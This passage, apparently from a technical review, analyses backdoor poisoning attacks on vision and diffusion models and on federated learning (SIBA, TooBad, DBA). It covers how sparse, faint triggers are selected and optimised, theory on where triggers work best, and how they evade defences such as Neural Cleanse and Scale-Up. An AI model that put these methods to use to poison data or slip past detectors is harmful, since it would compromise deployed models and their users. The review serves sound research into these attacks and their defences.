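t ← m · clip(t − αε · sign(g), −ε, ε).

Take a trigger with four entries, g = (0.5, −2, 1, −0.1) and k = 2. The absolute values are 0.5, 2, 1 and 0.1, so the mask selects the second and third entries. The loss falls when the second entry rises and the third one falls. At the limit the trigger is (0, ε, −ε, 0), and the predicted change in the loss is

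(−2)(ε) + (1)(−ε) = −3ε.

If the attacker had chosen the first and fourth entries instead, the best trigger would have been (−ε, 0, 0, ε), with a predicted change of −0.5ε − 0.1ε = −0.6ε. Both this trigger and the earlier one have an L0 norm of 2 and an L-infinity norm of ε, but the earlier one is five times as effective to first order.

The size of an entry's gradient determines whether SIBA selects the entry, but not how far it moves. In the example, the second and third entries both move by αε per iteration, although one gradient is twice the other. Gao and colleagues set α to 0.2, so an entry that keeps moving in the same direction reaches its limit after five iterations, when the mask is next due to be refreshed. They refresh the mask only periodically to keep the optimisation stable. If the selection changed in every iteration, many entries would return to zero before they had moved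 far.

SIBA can bring back an entry that it dropped at an earlier refresh, whereas Li, Xue and colleagues' elimination method removes pixels permanently. But SIBA can also swap any number of entries at once based on a single batch.

### What the lemma proves

Gao and colleagues support the ranking with a lemma. Let s = t − αg be the trigger after an ordinary gradient step, and let p be the trigger after the signed and clipped step. The attacker must keep at most k entries of p and set the others to zero. Assuming that α = 0 and the trigger starts at zero, they conclude that keeping the k entries with the largest |g| leaves the result closest to s in squared distance.

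Taken literally, this is trivially true. If the trigger starts at zero and the step is zero, s and p are both zero, so every choice of entries produces the same zero trigger. An earlier version of the paper by Gao and colleagues contains the same assumption, so it was not introduced in the final revision.

The proof in the appendix uses a different assumption. It gives every entry of p the size ε, which requires a full step from zero. Keeping entry j then changes its part of the squared distance from (αgⱼ)² to (α|gⱼ| − ε)², a difference of

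ε² − 2αε|gⱼ|.

A larger |gⱼ| makes this difference lower, so the k largest gradients give the k-entry trigger closest to s. The zero in the lemma may be a misprint for one. The proof also assumes that the attacker uses the whole budget, but if |gⱼ| is below ε/(2α), the difference is positive, and leaving that entry at zero would bring the trigger closer to s.

Even after this repair, the lemma covers only the first step. Suppose ε = 0.03, α = 0.2 and k = 1, and the search has reached t = (−0.03, 0) with g = (0.01, 0.02). Then s = (−0.032, −0.004) and p = (−0.03, −0.006). Keeping only the first entry of p gives a squared distance to s of 0.00002, and keeping only the second gives 0.00103. The closest trigger therefore keeps the first entry, but SIBA would keep the second because its gradient is larger.

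SIBA's choice may still be better, because the attacker wants a low loss and has no reason to stay close to s. To first order, dropping the first entry raises the loss by 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003, while moving the second to its limit lowers it by 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.0006. This argument supports ranking by |g| from any starting point, as long as the gradients stay roughly constant while the entries move, which they may not, especially when a hundred pixels change together. Top-k selection is therefore a reasonable rule, but it hasn't been proven to find the best mask.

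### Separating location from values

The experiments used CIFAR-10 and a subset of VGGFace2, a collection of face photographs. The subset has 400 training and 100 test images for each of 20 people, at 128 by 128 pixels. Gao and colleagues set k to 100 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 1,600 on VGGFace2, which is just under 10% of the image in both cases. They set ε to 8/255, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. They poisoned 1% of the training data, which is 500 images on CIFAR-10 and 80 on VGGFace2.

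They compared SIBA with two simpler triggers under the same limits. One was random noise at random positions. The other also used random positions, but they optimised its values with the same clipped step as SIBA. The ASRs were:

| Dataset and victim | Random noise | Random positions, optimised values | SIBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 2.87% | 88.49% | 97.60% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 1.48% | 66.44% | 91.22% |
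| VGGFace2, ResNet-18 | 1.74% | 27.79% | 96.21% |
| VGGFace2, VGG-16 | 4.63% | 41.68% | 96.37% |

An ASR of 2.87% on CIFAR-10 is possible only if the count excludes images that already belong to the target class, so these figures do not have the 10% minimum of Gong and colleagues' results. With ResNet-18, SIBA reduced clean accuracy only slightly, from 94.67% to 94.06% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.75% to 78.85% on VGGFace2.

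The difference between the last two columns measures the combined benefit of SIBA's chosen pixel positions and the values fitted to them. It is 9 points for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 68 points for the same architecture on VGGFace2. This is stronger evidence about location than the corner comparison in the previous section, because random positions are spread over the whole image rather than confined to one unpromising area. The experiment does not separate location from shape. It also doesn't test random values at SIBA's positions, so it can't show how much a good location would help without good values.

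Location matters much more on the faces, which Gao and colleagues attribute to the larger images. But the trigger covers nearly the same share of pixels as it does in the smaller images, and the training also differed. The VGGFace2 victim models were trained on fewer poisoned images, starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet and running for 30 passes at a low learning rate. Such a network may have little opportunity to learn an arbitrary faint pattern, so a trigger that already affects it would have a larger advantage. The experiments do not separate these explanations.

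In plots of SIBA's triggers, the pixels selected for the target label "airplane" lie along the fuselage and wings of a typical airplane, and Gao and colleagues report that triggers for other labels also follow the main body of the object. This agrees with Gong and colleagues' view that a trigger should go where it can influence the classifier, instead of in an unused corner. However, the evidence comes from looking at a few plots, and nobody measured how much the selected pixels overlap with the objects.

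SIBA also beat an image-wide trigger with the same ε, which reached 85.47% with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 while changing 1,020 of the 1,024 pixels. Every SIBA trigger satisfies the looser limits of the image-wide attack, so the best image-wide trigger must be at least as good. The image-wide attack therefore scored lower because its search did not find the best trigger, not because sparsity makes a trigger stronger. The plain nine-pixel checkerboard scored 100%, but SIBA's trigger is harder for people to see. Twenty volunteers tried to pick the altered image out of sets of five and were right 23% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

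### How the budget changes the comparison

Gao and colleagues varied k from 50 to 250 on CIFAR-10. SIBA's ASR passed 90% with 50 pixels. Optimised values at random positions needed about 150 pixels to do as well, and random noise needed about 200.

Random noise went from almost no effect at 100 pixels to about 90% at 200. A network can therefore learn a faint random pattern, but the one behind the low figure in the table was too weak at that poisoning rate. Pixel location matters most when few pixels can be changed, and less once there are enough for any pattern to succeed. The same was true of the other limits. With half the ε or half the poisoning rate, SIBA still exceeded 90% on CIFAR-10, whereas the two simpler triggers needed three or four times as much of either.

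The choice of target label moderately affected the ASR, which stayed above 90% on CIFAR-10 and above 75% on VGGFace2 across ten labels. Gao and colleagues also tried the harder version from BadNets, which aims to shift every triggered image to the next label. With 10% of the data poisoned, its ASR was 93.34%.

In all these tests the poisoned images had wrong labels, and a person checking the data might notice an airplane label on a picture of a dog. A clean-label attack avoids this by adding the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. It is harder, because the network can classify those images correctly without using the trigger. For this test Gao and colleagues doubled both limits, to 200 pixels and 16/255. The ASRs on CIFAR-10 were:

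| Poisoning rate | Random noise | Random positions, optimised values | SIBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.91% | 46.49% | 75.57% |
| 3% | 45.58% | 59.87% | 76.89% |
| 4% | 68.89% | 61.22% | 86.30% |
| 5% | 79.81% | 73.47% | 91.73% |

At 5%, the attacker has altered half of the airplane images, which is a lot for an outside supplier. SIBA did best at every rate, but at 4% and 5% random noise did 6 to 8 points better than optimised values at random positions. Optimising a trigger on a clean surrogate evidently doesn't guarantee a better backdoor. With one figure per setting, the gap could be chance, but it could also be real, since a pattern that resembles the target class adds little new information to an image of that class, whereas random noise adds more. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that, with correct labels, SIBA may not reach a high ASR at 100 pixels.

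### When the surrogate differs from the victim

In the main experiments, the surrogate and victim models had the same architecture, and the attacker used the whole training set to design the trigger. A real supplier might have neither advantage.

To test the first problem, Gao and colleagues paired ResNet-18, ResNet-34, VGG-16 and VGG-19 in every combination on CIFAR-10. The ASR fluctuated but stayed high. These are fairly easy conditions for transfer, because all four are convolutional networks trained on the same images.

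In the experiments on the second problem, the attacker had only part of the training set. With 10% of it, the surrogate's clean accuracy was 70.65%, but its trigger had an ASR of 97.10% on the victim, almost the same as with all the data. With 5%, the surrogate's accuracy fell to 57.55% and the ASR to 65.44%. So the surrogate does not have to be a good classifier, as long as its gradients point to roughly the right pixels.

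SIBA was less successful in an independent test. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions. The attacker in this test is a company that adapts CLIP for a customer by keeping the image encoder frozen and training only a small added network, which adjusts the text prompt to each image. The test used 1,600 pixels and an ε of 8/255, as Gao and colleagues had for faces, but poisoned 10% of the images.

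Across ten datasets, SIBA's ASR averaged 66.30% on classes that appeared in training and 52.18% on classes that did not. On the training classes, it ranged from 19.90% on ImageNet to 94.67% on a set of satellite images. Clean accuracy on those classes averaged 75.91%, compared with 82.19% for models without a backdoor. This drop is much larger than in the original experiments.

Jindal and colleagues attribute the low ASR to sparsity, because 1,600 pixels are only about 3% of the larger images that CLIP uses. The frozen encoder may also have contributed, since the victim can't learn new filters for a faint pattern. But the frozen encoder can't be the whole explanation, because an image-wide trigger with half the ε reached 99.04% in the same setting, although the attacker had optimised that trigger and the small network together.

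### Defences with mixed results

Gao and colleagues conclude that SIBA resists the defences they tried. Their own figures are less uniform than that.

Anti-backdoor learning relies on networks learning poisoned examples unusually quickly. It sets aside the training examples whose loss looks suspicious early on and later trains the model to unlearn them. The results varied widely between architectures:

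| Dataset and victim | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 97.60% | 22.71% | 94.06% | 88.33% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 91.22% | 94.00% | 92.84% | 82.41% |
| VGGFace2, ResNet-18 | 96.21% | 74.74% | 78.85% | 72.45% |
| VGGFace2, VGG-16 | 96.37% | 96.53% | 86.15% | 77.20% |

On the same dataset, the defence removed most of the attack in the first row and none of it in the second. Gao and colleagues attribute the failures to the loss not distinguishing SIBA's poisoned examples from clean ones, though in the first row it apparently did distinguish them well enough. In the VGG-16 rows, the defence lowered clean accuracy by about ten points without weakening the attack. Nobody could have predicted these outcomes from the trigger alone, so a defender would have to test the method on the specific network.

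Scale-Up looks for triggers at test time by multiplying an image's pixel values and checking whether the prediction stays the same, as it often does for triggered images. On CIFAR-10, it caught 58% of triggered images with ResNet-18 and 40% with VGG-16. It wrongly flagged about 21% of clean images with both. On VGGFace2, it caught less than 3% of triggered images and wrongly flagged over 8% of clean ones, which is worse than flagging images at random.

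Gao and colleagues report an ASR after Scale-Up of 41.84% in the best case and 97.80% in the worst. These figures are 100% minus the share of triggered images that the defence caught. The worst-case figure is higher than the 96.21% that SIBA achieved with no defence. The true ASR would be a little lower, because some triggered images get past the filter without fooling the classifier.

Fine-pruning removes the channels of a network that are least active on clean images, in the hope that the backdoor uses them. On CIFAR-10, the ASR stayed high even after heavy pruning. On VGGFace2, it fell below 80% only after pruning removed more than 400 of the 512 channels, by which point clean accuracy had dropped sharply. STRIP and SentiNet also failed to detect the backdoor. STRIP overlays other images on an input and flags predictions that stay too confident, but triggered and clean images gave similar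 results. SentiNet searches for a small region that dominates the prediction, and SIBA's pixels do not form one.

Another method, MNTD, trains a second classifier to recognise backdoored models from their outputs. On ten backdoored and ten clean models, it scored 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only twenty models, this is weak evidence about whether MNTD can detect these backdoors.

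Neural Cleanse did not flag the backdoored models either. Gao and colleagues suggest that SIBA changes too few pixels for the search to find them. This explanation is strange, since Neural Cleanse is designed to find small triggers. Jindal and colleagues give a more convincing explanation, that a search for sparse patterns tends to push a few pixels to extreme values and so can't reproduce a trigger that is faint everywhere.

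Their own detector, CLIP-Inspector, drops the preference for sparsity. For each label, it searches for a faint change to the whole image, at most 4/255 per value, that flips predictions on 1,000 unrelated photographs. It flags a label if the search succeeds unusually easily. It identified the target label in all ten SIBA models built on CLIP and flagged no other labels. Their adapted version of Neural Cleanse found none of the ten targets and wrongly flagged 32 other labels.

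Jindal and colleagues trained the models further on correctly labelled images with the recovered pattern added, which cut SIBA's average ASR from 66.30% to 5.76%. The recovered pattern was dense and SIBA's trigger was sparse, but their effects were similar enough for this repair to work, so the detector doesn't need to find the same pixels as the attacker. The backdoor in these models was weaker than the one in Gao and colleagues' classifiers, and nobody has reported CLIP-Inspector's results on those classifiers. The repair also requires some clean, labelled images, which detection does not.

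### The same limits in a diffusion model

Truong and Le (2026), in *TooBad*, applied SIBA's two limits to diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. The attacker adds the trigger to the starting noise. Since there are no classes, the attacker chooses a target image, such as a picture of a fedora, instead of a target label. The backdoored model should produce that image when the noise contains the trigger and ordinary images otherwise.

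As in SIBA, the attacker designs the trigger on a clean model before any poisoning. Let n be the starting noise, y the target image and M(n + t, r) the partly denoised image at step r. The attacker minimises the average of

‖a(r)y + b(r)n − M(n + t, r)‖²

over random noise and random steps. The numbers a(r) and b(r) set how much image and how much noise a picture should contain at step r. The first two terms therefore describe a noisy version of the target image, and the trigger should steer the clean model towards it. Poisoning then has less left to teach.

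After each gradient step, Truong and Le clip every entry of the trigger to between −0.15 and 0.15, keep the largest 20% and set the rest to zero. On CIFAR-10, this allows about 614 of the 3,072 values to be nonzero. The limit of 0.15 is not comparable with SIBA's 0.03, because it applies to noise with a standard deviation of 1, while SIBA's applies to pixels between 0 and 1.

TooBad also differs from SIBA in how it selects entries, ranking them by the size of their trigger values rather than by their gradients. In the first step from zero, the two rankings agree because the largest gradients produce the largest values. But if more than 20% of the entries reach the clipping limit of 0.15, they tie for first place, and their size doesn't determine which ones are selected.

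Truong and Le compared TooBad with two earlier attacks on CIFAR-10. VillanDiffusion uses a fixed picture of a stop sign as its trigger, and UIBDiffusion optimises a faint trigger with the help of an image classifier. Here the ASR is the share of generated images that closely match the target image:

| Poisoning rate | VillanDiffusion | UIBDiffusion | TooBad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
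| 1% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| 5% | 38% | 16% | 98% |
| 10% | 96% | 74% | 99% |

TooBad uses VillanDiffusion's method of inserting the backdoor, so most of the difference between those two columns probably comes from the trigger. Some may come from the poisoned images, because TooBad blends its trigger over the whole image while VillanDiffusion pastes a patch. The optimised trigger also took less training. At a poisoning rate of 5%, TooBad came close to 100% within five passes through the data. Designing the trigger took about five minutes, compared with two hours for a full training run of 50 passes.

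The attacker here fine-tunes the model and then publishes it, so these low poisoning rates do not describe what an outside data supplier could achieve. Truong and Le also did not test random positions, so their results do not show whether the choice of elements matters in a diffusion model as it does in a classifier.

The SIBA paper removes each limit in turn and runs three defences that try to reconstruct the trigger. With both limits in place, none of the defences detected anything. Their detection rates rose to 3%, 12% and 14% without the L0 limit, and to 10%, 77% and 100% without the L-infinity limit. Keeping each change small therefore did much more to hide this trigger than limiting the number of changes. UIBDiffusion's faint trigger also escaped all three defences, so a strict L0 limit may not be necessary to evade them.

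## What solvable models predict about small triggers

SIBA's experiments show that a trigger's location matters but don't explain why, because nobody can write down exactly what a deep network learns from poisoned data. This is sometimes possible for simpler classifiers, and four theory papers do it, mostly for two-class problems and triggers that are added to the input. Their assumptions differ, but their results all favour putting the trigger where clean data vary little or not at all.

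### Room for a second rule

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) examines when a backdoor can exist. It assumes that the learner has a fixed family of classifiers, at least one of which labels all clean data correctly, and picks any classifier with the fewest training errors. The attacker knows the data distribution and the correct labels. The attack counts as successful only if some classifier in the family fits the clean and poisoned examples together without error.

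Under these assumptions, whether a successful attack exists depends on a quantity called memorisation capacity. This is the largest number of separate sets of inputs that the family can label in every possible way without changing its answers on clean data. A successful attack exists if and only if this capacity is at least one, counting only sets that an allowed trigger can produce.

If inputs have d elements but the clean data occupy only s dimensions, the capacity of linear classifiers is at least d − s. For example, if a linear classifier can separate two MNIST digits perfectly and 100 of the 784 pixels are black in every clean image, the capacity is at least 100. If the clean data instead fill a solid convex region and triggered inputs must stay inside it, the capacity of linear classifiers is zero. More flexible families of classifiers can have nonzero capacity even when clean data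 fill the whole input space.

The number of poisoned examples this attack needs does not depend on the number of clean ones, so poisoned examples can be a tiny share of the training set. But the number may still be large, because it grows with the flexibility of the classifier family (d + 1 for linear classifiers with d inputs) divided by the failure rate the attacker will accept. With CIFAR-10 images (d = 3,072) and a 5% failure rate, that is 3,073/0.05, or about 61,000, times an unspecified constant. We therefore can't infer much from the guarantee about an attacker with 500 poisoned images.

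Manoj and Blum also describe a case in which the learner can notice the poisoning. The margin is the gap between the clean data and the best decision boundary. If the trigger's L2 norm is no larger than the margin, a learner that requires that margin cannot fit a heavily poisoned training set perfectly. Limiting the trigger's L0 norm does not give the same protection, because a single pixel may change by more than the margin.

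### How large the trigger has to be

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, ask how large a trigger's L2 norm must be for an attack to succeed. They assume that each class follows a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, and that the data vary in every direction. The attacker poisons a fixed share of n training examples. A clean model's error falls like n^(−γ) for some positive γ, and they assume that learning from the poisoned data is equally fast. An attack succeeds if the poisoned model's error, on both clean and triggered inputs, stays within a constant factor of the clean model's error as n grows.

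They prove that, among all triggers of a given length, the best one points in the direction of smallest variance. They also prove that even in that direction, the trigger's length must grow at least as fast as √(ln n).

The logarithm comes from the overlap between triggered and clean data. The error bound includes the probability that a clean input lies more than a quarter of the trigger's length L from its class average, measured along the trigger. For a Gaussian with standard deviation σ in that direction, this probability is at most

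2 exp(−L²/(32σ²)).

In the simplest version of the bound, the overlap falls as fast as n^(−γ) if

L² ≥ 32γσ² ln n.

Going from a thousand examples to a million doubles ln n, so this length grows by a factor of only 1.41, while halving σ halves the length.

As the victim collects more data, a fixed trigger's overlap stays the same while the clean model's error keeps falling. The standard for success therefore becomes stricter, but this does not mean that a working trigger stops working.

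If clean data do not vary in some direction, σ is zero and the overlap disappears however short the trigger is. Wang and colleagues prove that a trigger of any positive length then succeeds as the training set grows without limit. A learner with limited data may still fail to distinguish a tiny shift from no shift. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks*, a later paper on the same question, also objects that a constant factor can be very large, so an attack may meet the definition of success and still often fail.

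Wang and colleagues tested trigger directions on simulated two-dimensional data with 100 training examples, 20% of them poisoned. Triggers along the axis with the smaller variance gave the lowest error on triggered inputs, but that axis was also perpendicular to the difference between the classes, so either property could explain the result. They also trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 images with a square patch as the trigger. Raising the patch's pixel value from 15 to 30, on a scale of 0 to 255, raised the ASR from 87% to 99% and clean accuracy from 90% to 93%.

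### Why a stronger training trigger can backfire

An attacker can exaggerate the trigger in the training data, but the trigger used at test time may have to be a modest sticker. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) therefore fixes the test trigger and varies the strength α of the training trigger. It assumes two Gaussian classes with opposite means and the same covariance, and a linear classifier trained with a penalty on large weights. The trigger is almost perpendicular to the difference between the class means. The attacker adds it only to examples of one class and relabels them as the other.

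An image with two pixels illustrates the mechanism. The numbers are invented, and the training set is large enough that sampling noise doesn't matter. The object pixel averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a variance of 0.9. The border pixel is always 0 in clean images. The attacker takes 10% of the training set, all from the −1 class, sets each image's border pixel to α and changes its label to +1.

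The classifier gives each image the score

w₁ × (object pixel) + w₂ × (border pixel),

and a positive score means the target label, +1. With a squared loss and a weight penalty of 0.1, Flynn and colleagues' formulas give

w₁ = (0.08 + 0.09α²)/(0.2 + 0.19α²),

w₂ = 0.28α/(0.2 + 0.19α²).

The last two columns show the score of an average triggered image from the −1 class:

| Training strength α | w₁ | w₂ | Score with a test trigger of 1 | Score with a test trigger of α |
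|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.33 | −0.07 | −0.32 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.44 | −0.03 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.15 | −0.33 | 0.99 |

With a test trigger of 1, only the training strength of 1 flips the average image. A weaker training trigger changes the weights too little. With a very strong one, the classifier can fit the poisoned examples using a small w₂, the weight on the trigger. Giving those examples a score of 1 requires −w₁ + αw₂ = 1, where α is the training strength, so w₂ is about (1 + w₁)/α, which shrinks as α grows. A modest test trigger multiplied by that small weight has little effect.

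This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that larger triggers work better. They use the same trigger in training and testing, so a stronger test trigger makes up for the smaller weight, as the last column shows.

Flynn and colleagues prove that the weight along the trigger has a single peak under the squared loss. Under the logistic loss, they prove that it eventually falls towards zero, at least as fast as (log α)/α. The logistic loss is almost flat for examples that the classifier already gets right by a wide margin, so strongly triggered examples hardly influence the weights.

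### Why clean accuracy can rise

The table also shows w₁ rising with α. At α = 0, the poisoned examples are just mislabelled images, and they pull the classifier away from the true difference between the classes. As the trigger gets stronger, the classifier can fit them using the border pixel, with little change to w₁. In the limit, w₁ reaches 0.474, below the 0.5 that clean training would give, so a stronger trigger undoes only part of the damage from the poisoning.

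A larger w₁ does not automatically improve accuracy, since doubling every weight of a linear classifier changes none of its decisions. The improvement depends on noise. When the number of input elements is comparable to the number of training examples, random quirks of the sample leave errors in all the weights, and these errors add a variance ζ to every score. If h is the average score of a clean +1 image and b is a constant set by the data, clean accuracy is approximately

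Φ(h/√(bh² + ζ)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. Take b = 1 and ζ = 0.25. Raising h from 1 to 1.2 then raises the accuracy from 81.4% to 82.2%. If ζ were zero, h would cancel out and the accuracy would be 84.1% in both cases.

This explains why analyses that assume unlimited data miss the effect. Flynn and colleagues calculate that ζ makes up about 20% of the score's variance for the CIFAR-10 data in their experiments. The calculation of clean accuracy is simplified by treating ζ as fixed while α changes.

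### Checks on photographs

Flynn and colleagues tested these predictions on the airplanes and automobiles in CIFAR-10, with about 9,600 training images and a poisoning rate of 5%. The trigger was a 2 by 2 patch in the top left corner, so it changed 4 pixels, or 12 channel values. Its L2 norm ranged from 0 to 1.5 in training and was 0.5 in testing, or about 0.14 per channel value.

With logistic regression, clean accuracy rose as the training trigger got stronger, while the ASR peaked and then fell. Both curves closely followed the theory. A ResNet-18, which the proofs do not cover, showed the same pattern over 25 runs. This is good evidence that the peak is not limited to linear classifiers, though only for one pair of classes and one patch.

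To test the effect of variance, the experiment used 20 eigenvectors of the images' covariance matrix as triggers, all with the same L2 norm. The covariance matrix scales an eigenvector without changing its direction, and the eigenvalue is the variance of the data in that direction. The attack on ResNet-18 worked best along the directions with low variance.

In the two-pixel example, the border pixel's weight at α = 1 would be 0.13 instead of 0.72 if its variance were 0.9 instead of 0. A large weight on a pixel that varies makes the scores of clean images noisy, so training keeps that weight small. For a fixed α, the squared-loss theory predicts that the trigger weight is largest when the trigger lies in the direction of smallest variance.

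An eigenvector of image data usually involves pixels all over the image, so this experiment used dense triggers. Moving the small patch to places with different variances would have tested the prediction for sparse triggers more directly, but Flynn and colleagues did not do this.

### What a single poisoned example can do

Wang and colleagues' theorem assumes that a fixed share of the data is poisoned. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that one example can be enough if it is sufficiently large. Their attacker does not see any training data, but needs to know:

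- the largest L2 norm R of a clean input;
- the number of training examples n;
- the model's architecture, the learning algorithm and its regularisation constant C;
- a bound B on the size of the model's scores.

To make a linear regression model output an exact number, the attacker also has to query the poisoned model. For a neural network, the attacker needs a bound on how quickly the output changes near the poisoned example.

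The proof is simplest for a linear classifier when all clean inputs are zero in some direction. The learner minimises

½‖w‖² + C × (sum of max(0, 1 − label × score)).

The attacker adds one example of length r in the unused direction, labelled +1, with r greater than 1/√C. No other example affects the weight in that direction. If the example's score after training were below 1, balancing the penalty against the loss would make this weight equal to Cr. The score would then be r × Cr = Cr², which is greater than 1, a contradiction. The score must therefore be at least 1.

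At test time, the attacker adds B times the poisoned example to an input, which raises its score by at least B. The score started no lower than −B, so it is now at least 0 and the classifier outputs the target label. Clean inputs have no component in the unused direction, so the classifier classifies them exactly as it would have without the poisoning.

If there is no unused direction, the attacker chooses one at random. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to every clean input. If the cosine of the angle is never larger than c in absolute value, the attack needs

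r > ½(ncR + √(n²c²R² + 4/C)).

The product ncR allows for the worst case, in which all the clean examples counteract the poisoned one. With n = 1,000, R = 1, c = 0.1 and C = 1, r must be just over 100, so the poisoned example is a hundred times as long as the longest clean input, and almost any check of the training data would detect it.

Much smaller examples worked in practice. Peinemann and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10 into vehicles and animals and used a poisoned example no longer than the longest clean image. In their classification experiments, the poisoned models gave every triggered test input the target label and lost at most a modest amount of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, however, the test trigger was about four times as long as the longest image. A change that large cannot fit within the valid range of pixel values, and clipping would remove much of it. Peinemann and colleagues leave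 open whether ordinary data checks would catch the attack.

### From low variance to a few pixels

None of the four papers states a theorem for triggers with an L0 limit, so applying their results to sparse triggers requires an inference. For defenders, *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* (2023) offers proven guarantees for individual predictions when an attacker can change only a limited number of input elements in training, testing or both.

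Suppose that pixels vary independently, so the covariance matrix is diagonal, and that the two classes have the same average at every pixel the trigger changes. Let sⱼ² be the variance of pixel j, tⱼ the trigger's change to it, and λ the weight penalty. With plenty of data, a squared loss and the same trigger in training and testing, Flynn and colleagues' formulas imply that the average triggered image's score depends on the trigger only through

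t₁²/(λ + s₁²) + t₂²/(λ + s₂²) + …

A larger sum gives a higher score for the target label. Four pixels, each changed by 0.5, with λ = 0.01, contribute the following amounts:

| Pixel variance | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|
| 0.09 | 2.5 |
| 0.04 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 12.5 |
| 0 | 25 |

If a trigger can change k pixels, with the same limit on each change, the best choice is the k pixels with the least variance. This is also a top-k ranking, but by variance instead of gradient. For a one-pixel trigger, an always-black border pixel is a best choice because it has no variance, which fits the success of BadNets' corner pixel on MNIST.

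The inference is best supported for pixels that never vary in clean data. Changing one of them moves the image in a direction in which clean data do not vary, so the results of Manoj and Blum and of Peinemann and colleagues apply if their other assumptions hold. The attacker may still need more than one pixel, because each pixel's value can change only within its valid range. If unused pixels are 0 in clean images and can rise to at most 1, Peinemann and colleagues' condition for a linear classifier holds when the attacker uses more than B²/C of them. For B = 3 and C = 1, this is at least ten pixels. Fewer might also work, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

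Real pixels are correlated, so by the same formulas the best pixel to change is the one that is easiest to predict from the others, even if its own variance is high. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 0.09, and the correlation between them is 0.99. Changing one of them by 0.5 contributes 12.1 to the sum, compared with 2.5 if they were independent. A patch of sky may be bright in one photograph and dark in another, but a pixel in it nearly always matches its neighbours, so a classifier can detect one that doesn't.

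The variance argument also conflicts with the gradient rankings that SIBA uses. In the same diagonal model, a classifier trained on clean data gives pixel j a weight proportional to

μⱼ/(λ + sⱼ²),

where μⱼ is half the difference between the class averages at that pixel. An always-black pixel has μⱼ = 0, so its weight and gradient are both zero. Top-k selection on a clean linear surrogate would therefore rank it last, although it is an excellent place to teach the classifier a new rule. Gradients find pixels that already influence the surrogate and miss unused ones.

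The theory cannot show which approach is better, because Flynn and colleagues assume that the trigger is almost perpendicular to the difference between the classes, which excludes the influential pixels that SIBA selects. On CIFAR-10, Gong and colleagues found that a corner square did worse than pixels chosen by attention. That result does not show which approach is better either, because the corner of a photograph contains sky, grass or road and so varies between images, unlike MNIST's black corner.

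## Splitting a patch among federated clients: DBA and the 2026 audit

In federated learning, an attacker who controls several clients can give each one a different part of the trigger. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *DBA*, called this a distributed backdoor attack. They reported that it worked better and lasted longer than an attack by one client with the whole trigger. Researchers now often use DBA to test defences. In 2026, Lian and colleagues repeated the comparison with equal numbers of attackers. They found that most of the advantage came from the extra attackers, although splitting the trigger did help when the pieces were far apart.

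### One bar per client

The DBA trigger for CIFAR-10 is four white bars near the top left corner, in two rows of two. Each bar is 6 pixels wide and 1 pixel high, so the whole trigger changes 24 of the image's 1,024 pixels. Four malicious clients each add one bar to some of their training images and relabel those images as birds. At test time the attacker adds all four bars to an image, although no client trained on them together.

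In terms of masks, the attacker splits the full mask m into pieces that do not overlap:

m = m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + m₄.

Client i poisons its data with the mask mᵢ, a piece of the full mask m that the attacker uses at test time. Xie and colleagues chose the patch's location, shape and values by hand, as in BadNets, but they also had to choose which client gets which piece.

The same idea works on tabular data. In a set of loan records with 91 features, three clients each overwrote two features with values slightly above the largest in the data, so the full trigger has an L0 norm of 6.

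### Repeated and single-shot poisoning

Xie and colleagues compared DBA with a lone attacker who used the full trigger. In one test, where every attacker took part in every round, DBA had the higher ASR on all four datasets. The poisoning never stopped, so this test did not measure whether the backdoor persists without it.

In the single-shot test, each malicious client attacked once and scaled up its update, a technique that *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) calls model replacement. On the image datasets, Xie and colleagues multiplied the malicious update by 100. The server averaged ten updates and multiplied the result by a learning rate of 0.1, which cancelled the scaling, so the malicious update was applied at full size and the client's model almost replaced the global one. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* reports that in a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants,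 model replacement reached 50% backdoor accuracy with 8 malicious clients, while data poisoning needed 400. The single-shot results depend on scaling, so they do not apply to an attacker who can only change data.

The four DBA clients took turns attacking. On MNIST they attacked in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, and the lone attacker attacked in round 18. Both attacks reached a high ASR, but 50 rounds later DBA's ASR was still 89%, while the lone attacker's had fallen to 21%. The clients had to take turns because four scaled updates in the same round add up to a step about four times too large, which ruined the model's clean accuracy.

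DBA also did better than the lone attacker against two robust aggregation rules. One of them, FoolsGold, reduces the weight of clients that keep sending similar updates. On MNIST in round 30, DBA had an ASR of 91.55% against FoolsGold, and the lone attacker had 2.91%. But FoolsGold gave each of the four DBA clients almost the same weight as the lone attacker, so their combined weight was 3.98, compared with 1.00. Xie and colleagues attribute DBA's success to this combined weight.

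The evidence from the other rule, RFA, supports splitting slightly more. RFA replaces the average with an approximate geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. On MNIST, the DBA clients' updates were on average 1.03 to 1.48 away from this median, compared with 2.57 for the lone attacker's. This may be because a client that learns only one bar needs to change the model less. However, four attackers among ten participants also pull the median towards themselves, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting either.

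### Size, location and gap

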